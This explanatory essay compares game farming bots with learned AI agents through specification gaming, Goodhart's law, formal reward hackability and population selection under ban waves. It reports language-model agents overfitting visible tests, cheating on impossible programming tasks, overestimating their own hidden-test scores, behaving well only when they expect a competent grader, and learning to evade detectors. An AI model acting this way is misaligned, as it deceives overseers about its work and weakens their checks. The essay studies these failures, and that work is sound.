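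An agent can also fit its work too closely to a visible test without breaking any rule. Cole and colleagues gave agents example cases to practise on, then scored their work on those cases and on hidden ones. Scores averaged 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and Gemini 4 Argon's were 35 points lower. In one task, agents had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of the programming language Python. GPT-6.1 Sol made the practice programs run faster instead of improving the interpreter that runs every program.

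When Cole and colleagues asked the agents to predict their scores on the hidden cases, all 14 models overestimated, by 21 points on average. In a further experiment, the researchers gave agents an extra hour on two of the tasks and told some of them to check every change against the practice cases. Agents given this instruction kept their original work more often than those without it, but scored no better on the hidden cases.

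## How farming bots and learned agents compare

The CoastRunners boat and the hemp-picking bot in New World both collected a reward without doing what the reward's designer wanted. But the boat disappointed the researchers who trained it, while the hemp picker presumably earned its operator some money.

### Is a farming bot a case of specification gaming?

A sceptic could say that farming bots and learned agents have little in common. Dharna and colleagues write that machine learning often gives people "what you asked for but not what you wanted". The operator of a farming bot gets both. The bot's script also has no aims of its own, so no AI is misaligned. On this view, the only conflict is between a game company that wants engaged players and a bot business that wants something to sell.

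Specification gaming doesn't require a misaligned program. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a student who copies homework gets what they want, and the conflict is between people, as it is with a farming bot. This is still specification gaming because the copied answers satisfy the marking rule while the student learns nothing. A game's payout rule is also a specification, and a bot satisfies it without anyone playing the game.

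A farming bot may not satisfy even the letter of the rules, since the terms of service usually forbid it. *We Will Always Be One Step Ahead of Them* (De Paoli and Kerr, 2010), a study of cheating in the online role-playing game Tibia, cites the games researcher Mia Consalvo's distinction between hard rules, which are part of the game's code, and soft rules, which are not and are easier to break. The bot earns its rewards by following the hard rules, but it breaks a soft one. The student also breaks a soft rule if the school forbids copying. The boat had only hard rules to follow. Language models that exploited text games after someone told them to play fair are closer to the bot in this respect.

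The definition still excludes some of the gold trade. Stealing gold from another player's account is not specification gaming, because the thief does not meet any of the game's conditions for awarding gold.

Farming bots can therefore still be called specification gaming, but the sceptic's main point is right. We can learn from these bots how payout rules fail, but almost nothing about what an AI system might want.

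The Game Developer community post *What do bots tell us about MMORPG design?* puts more of the blame on the rules. It argues that players automate the killing of 300 wolves because the task is dull and the reward is valuable, whereas few people would let a program beat God of War for them. Designers could make such tasks fun, fair, or worthless. The argument is persuasive for people who automate their own characters, but an operator who sells gold doesn't care whether killing wolves is fun, although making it more enjoyable might leave the operator with fewer customers.

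### Hackable proxies

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. A policy, written π, is a complete rule for how to act, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true objective.

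In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the reverse. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal occurs, so leaving something out of a reward is sometimes safe.

The same test applies to a hypothetical online game. The designer wants attentive play and measures it by gold earned. A person earns 40 gold an hour, while a clumsier bot earns 30 but never logs off.

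| Policy | Gold per day | Gold with a daily cap of 120 | Attentive hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive player, 3 hours | 120 | 120 | 3 |
| Casual player, 1 hour | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Bot, 24 hours | 720 | 120 | 0 |
| Account that never logs in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching from the attentive player to the bot raises gold from 120 to 720 and lowers attentive play from three hours to none, so gold is hackable. Capped gold is still hackable, because the bot earns three times as much as the casual player. Without the casual player, capped gold would be unhackable, because the bot and the attentive player earn the same under the cap and the definition allows ties.

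Skalse and colleagues proved that this kind of repair can't fully succeed if policies can involve chance. If the attentive player skips one day in ten at random, that player averages 108 gold and 2.7 attentive hours, and the bot is ahead again with 120 gold and no attention. Any tie between a good policy and a bad one breaks in this way when the good one gets slightly worse. Among all possible policies, a proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true objective does, or if the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

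This makes the definition so strict that practically every payout rule in every online game is hackable, including those that no bot has exploited. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also point out that some reversals are harmless, because an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to stumble on a policy that solves climate change. In practice, hackability matters when someone finds the bad policy and has a reason to use it. People who can sell gold for dollars have such a reason, and some look for these policies full time.

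*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition should also require that the proxy was reasonable to begin with, and set a threshold below which the true reward counts as too low. Gold in the invented game is a reasonable proxy because, among human players, more gold means more play. The bot's zero hours would fall below any sensible threshold.

### Adversaries and ordinary optimisation

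Skalse and colleagues' definition does not distinguish an operator who switches to a bot from a training algorithm that drifts into a bad policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) makes this distinction and describes four ways a measure can diverge from the goal behind it.

In the regressional variant, the measure is the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. RuneBench's score for the best 15 seconds has this weakness. In the extremal variant, very high scores occur only in conditions unlike those in which the measure used to work. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant's earlier post, uses basketball as an example. Height helps players, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a teacher who changes the grades.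 In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the measure.

The best-known game-playing agents fit the variants that need no adversary. The boat is an extremal case because score and progress went together for people who raced, but not for a boat in a lagoon. The Doom agent is another extremal case because its imitation of the game was built from recordings of random play and was unreliable in situations they didn't cover. The NetHack agent that hallucinated the Oracle fits the causal variant best because it changed what the software checked without changing what was true.

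Bot operators are adversaries of the type that Manheim and Garrabrant name after the cobra. According to a story they treat as doubtful, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the adversary finds something that affects the measure but that the rule-maker ignored because it had always been constant. In an online game, this could be the number of hours a character can play in a day, which designers could safely ignore while every player had to sleep.

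A character that never sleeps is also an extremal case, so the variants overlap, as Manheim and Garrabrant say they often do. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category, and that it depends on who is involved while the other categories describe statistics. But who is involved matters when comparing bots with learned agents, because an adversary changes which defences work. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests keeping a measure secret from people who might game it. CipSoft, the company behind Tibia, refused to discuss how it detected bots for this reason. Secrecy can't protect a reward function from the agent that trains on it, because training has to give the agent the reward.

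The distinction between the two groups is also changing. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described its language models as too weak for adversarial strategies but warned that later models might be capable of them. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from reward seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. The boat hacked its reward without any concept of reward. Meinke argues that current models tend to seek reward, so they behave well if they expect a competent grader and badly if they expect none. Such a model is more like an operator's bots that act human only when a game master approaches than it is like the boat.

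### The two groups side by side

| | Farming bots | Learned agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the objective | The designer writes the payout rules, and the operator decides which payouts to collect | The research team, which may borrow a game's score |
| Who searches for the loophole | The operator, or a programmer who sells bots | The training algorithm, though a language model may also search during a task |
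| What the rules pay for | Kills, materials or time in matches, which interest operators if the proceeds sell | Whatever the reward function counts, whether or not anyone wants it |
| Who is harmed | Other players and the game company | The research team, which gets a misleading result, and later anyone who relies on the agent |
| How people detect it | Player reports, server logs and staff checks | Watching the agent, or comparing its reward with a separate measure |
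| What follows a fix | Operators change their software, open new accounts or move elsewhere | The team retrains the agent, which may find another loophole |

The two differ most in the last row. De Paoli and Kerr studied what happened after CipSoft introduced a detection tool and began banning about 5,000 accounts a month in early 2009. Two companies were openly selling bots for Tibia, one of them for €10 a year per computer. The bans frightened their customers. In an informal forum poll, 34 of 107 people said they had stopped using bots because of the first wave.

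The sellers then tried to work out how the tool detected bots, and asked their customers for help. One seller guessed that it searched chat logs for the names of well-known bots. A customer replied that they had written such names thousands of times without a ban, and another had been banned without ever mentioning bots, so the guess was probably wrong. These people shared evidence and ruled out explanations together, whereas the StarCraft II agents that kept farming shields after a patch had no such discussion and trained on a reward that farming still increased.

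### Do more capable agents exploit rewards more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) made the first systematic study of this question in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: highway traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on the flawed rewards, making them more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and measured how much of the true reward they earned. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents earned more of the flawed one. In four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain network size.

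In one traffic case, the researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car before it merged. The many cars already on the highway kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the stopped car made no progress and the average journey took longer.

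*Embedded Agency* (2019) leads one to expect such jumps in extremal cases, which it describes as hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The jumps occurred even with a good proxy, as Pan and colleagues found that the flawed and true rewards were positively correlated in most cases.

Riverraid was an exception. Agents were rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents generally flew better and scored more points. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, which let them survive without playing.

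Pan and colleagues also tested three ways of detecting bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. The chance that a detector ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one ranged from 45% to 89%, while random guessing would give 50%. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and each test covered only 10 to 23 agents.

Later tests on language models have given mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of tasks, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (2026), by contrast, found that stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests in long programming projects, though even the strongest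 had one.

Studies comparing different sizes of the same kind of model have also found conflicting effects of size. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the hacking rate fell from 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training) to 18.3% for one with 32 billion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that exploitation of a weak grader rose by about 25 percentage points during training in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters alike. But in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked 8% of the time, while models with 7 to 8 billion hacked 45% to 50% of the time.

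Much of this makes sense if capability helps a model both to find loopholes and to do the task properly. A very weak model can do neither. On an impossible task, extra skill can only help a model cheat, since there is no other way to pass, but on a hard task a stronger model has less need to cheat. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less hacking among models that solved more problems, but couldn't rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, a more skilled agent couldn't achieve both high speed and short journeys, because it got more reward by stopping the car.

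Training also affects exploit rates. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, does not infer a general effect of scale from hacking rates across different models. It notes that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had the highest exploit rate in Thaman's tests, is DeepSeek-V3 with additional reinforcement learning, and that V3's rate was only 0.6%. Pan and colleagues showed that greater capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, but the later evidence doesn't show that it always does.

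### Can profit and bans make scripts act like an optimiser?

A single script never improves, but a population of scripts might, because operators keep and copy the ones that earn well and survive bans. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as a form of selection pressure. *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* (McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues, 2026) treats natural selection as a learning process.

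Reinforcement learning even follows an equation from evolutionary biology. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived the Price equation for language models in training:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

T is the average level of some trait in a population, s is how strongly one member shows it, and ω is the factor by which that member's share of the population grows. The first term, selection, is positive if members with the trait multiply faster. The second, transmission, covers changes in the trait itself from one generation to the next. In training, the population is the outputs a model might produce, while for farming bots it could be the accounts in a game.

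Suppose half the bots in a game run for eight hours a day and half run nonstop. A ban wave closes 20% of the eight-hour accounts and 80% of the nonstop ones, and operators replace the closed accounts by copying the surviving scripts in proportion to their numbers. Half of all accounts survive, so ω is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for an eight-hour bot and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for a nonstop one. With s = 1 for eight-hour bots and 0 for the others, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.6 − 0.5 = 0.3, and the eight-hour share rises from 50% to 80%. A second wave with the same ban rates raises it to 94%, even if the operators don't know why some of their bots survived.

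Traits that do nothing useful can spread in the same way, which Soubki and colleagues call hitchhiking. If the eight-hour scripts also happen to fish, the game fills with fishing bots, and the company might wrongly conclude that fishing had become more profitable.

Selection can't create a trait that no member of the population has. If every bot runs nonstop, ban waves alone will never produce one that takes breaks, so somebody has to write it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, where a behaviour's growth depends on how common it already is as well as on how well it scores. But a neural network usually gives even unlikely actions a small probability, whereas a script gives most actions none.

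Rewriting scripts counts toward the equation's transmission term. If operators also rewrite half of the remaining nonstop scripts after the first wave, that adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the eight-hour share reaches 90%.

A population of scripted bots can act like a limited optimiser that depends on people for new ideas. It optimises for profit after bans, so a company that keeps using the same detection rule favours the bots that rule misses. Pan and colleagues similarly warned that a learned agent in training would learn to evade its detector.

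How much selection changes real bot populations is unknown. Some Counter-Strike 2 operators lost most of their accounts in a ban wave while others lost none, a difference that would make selection possible. In Tibia, deliberate redesign is better documented than selection. Game companies could distinguish the two by comparing bots before and after each ban wave. New bots that resemble the survivors would suggest copying, while traits that no earlier bot had would show that someone had rewritten the software.
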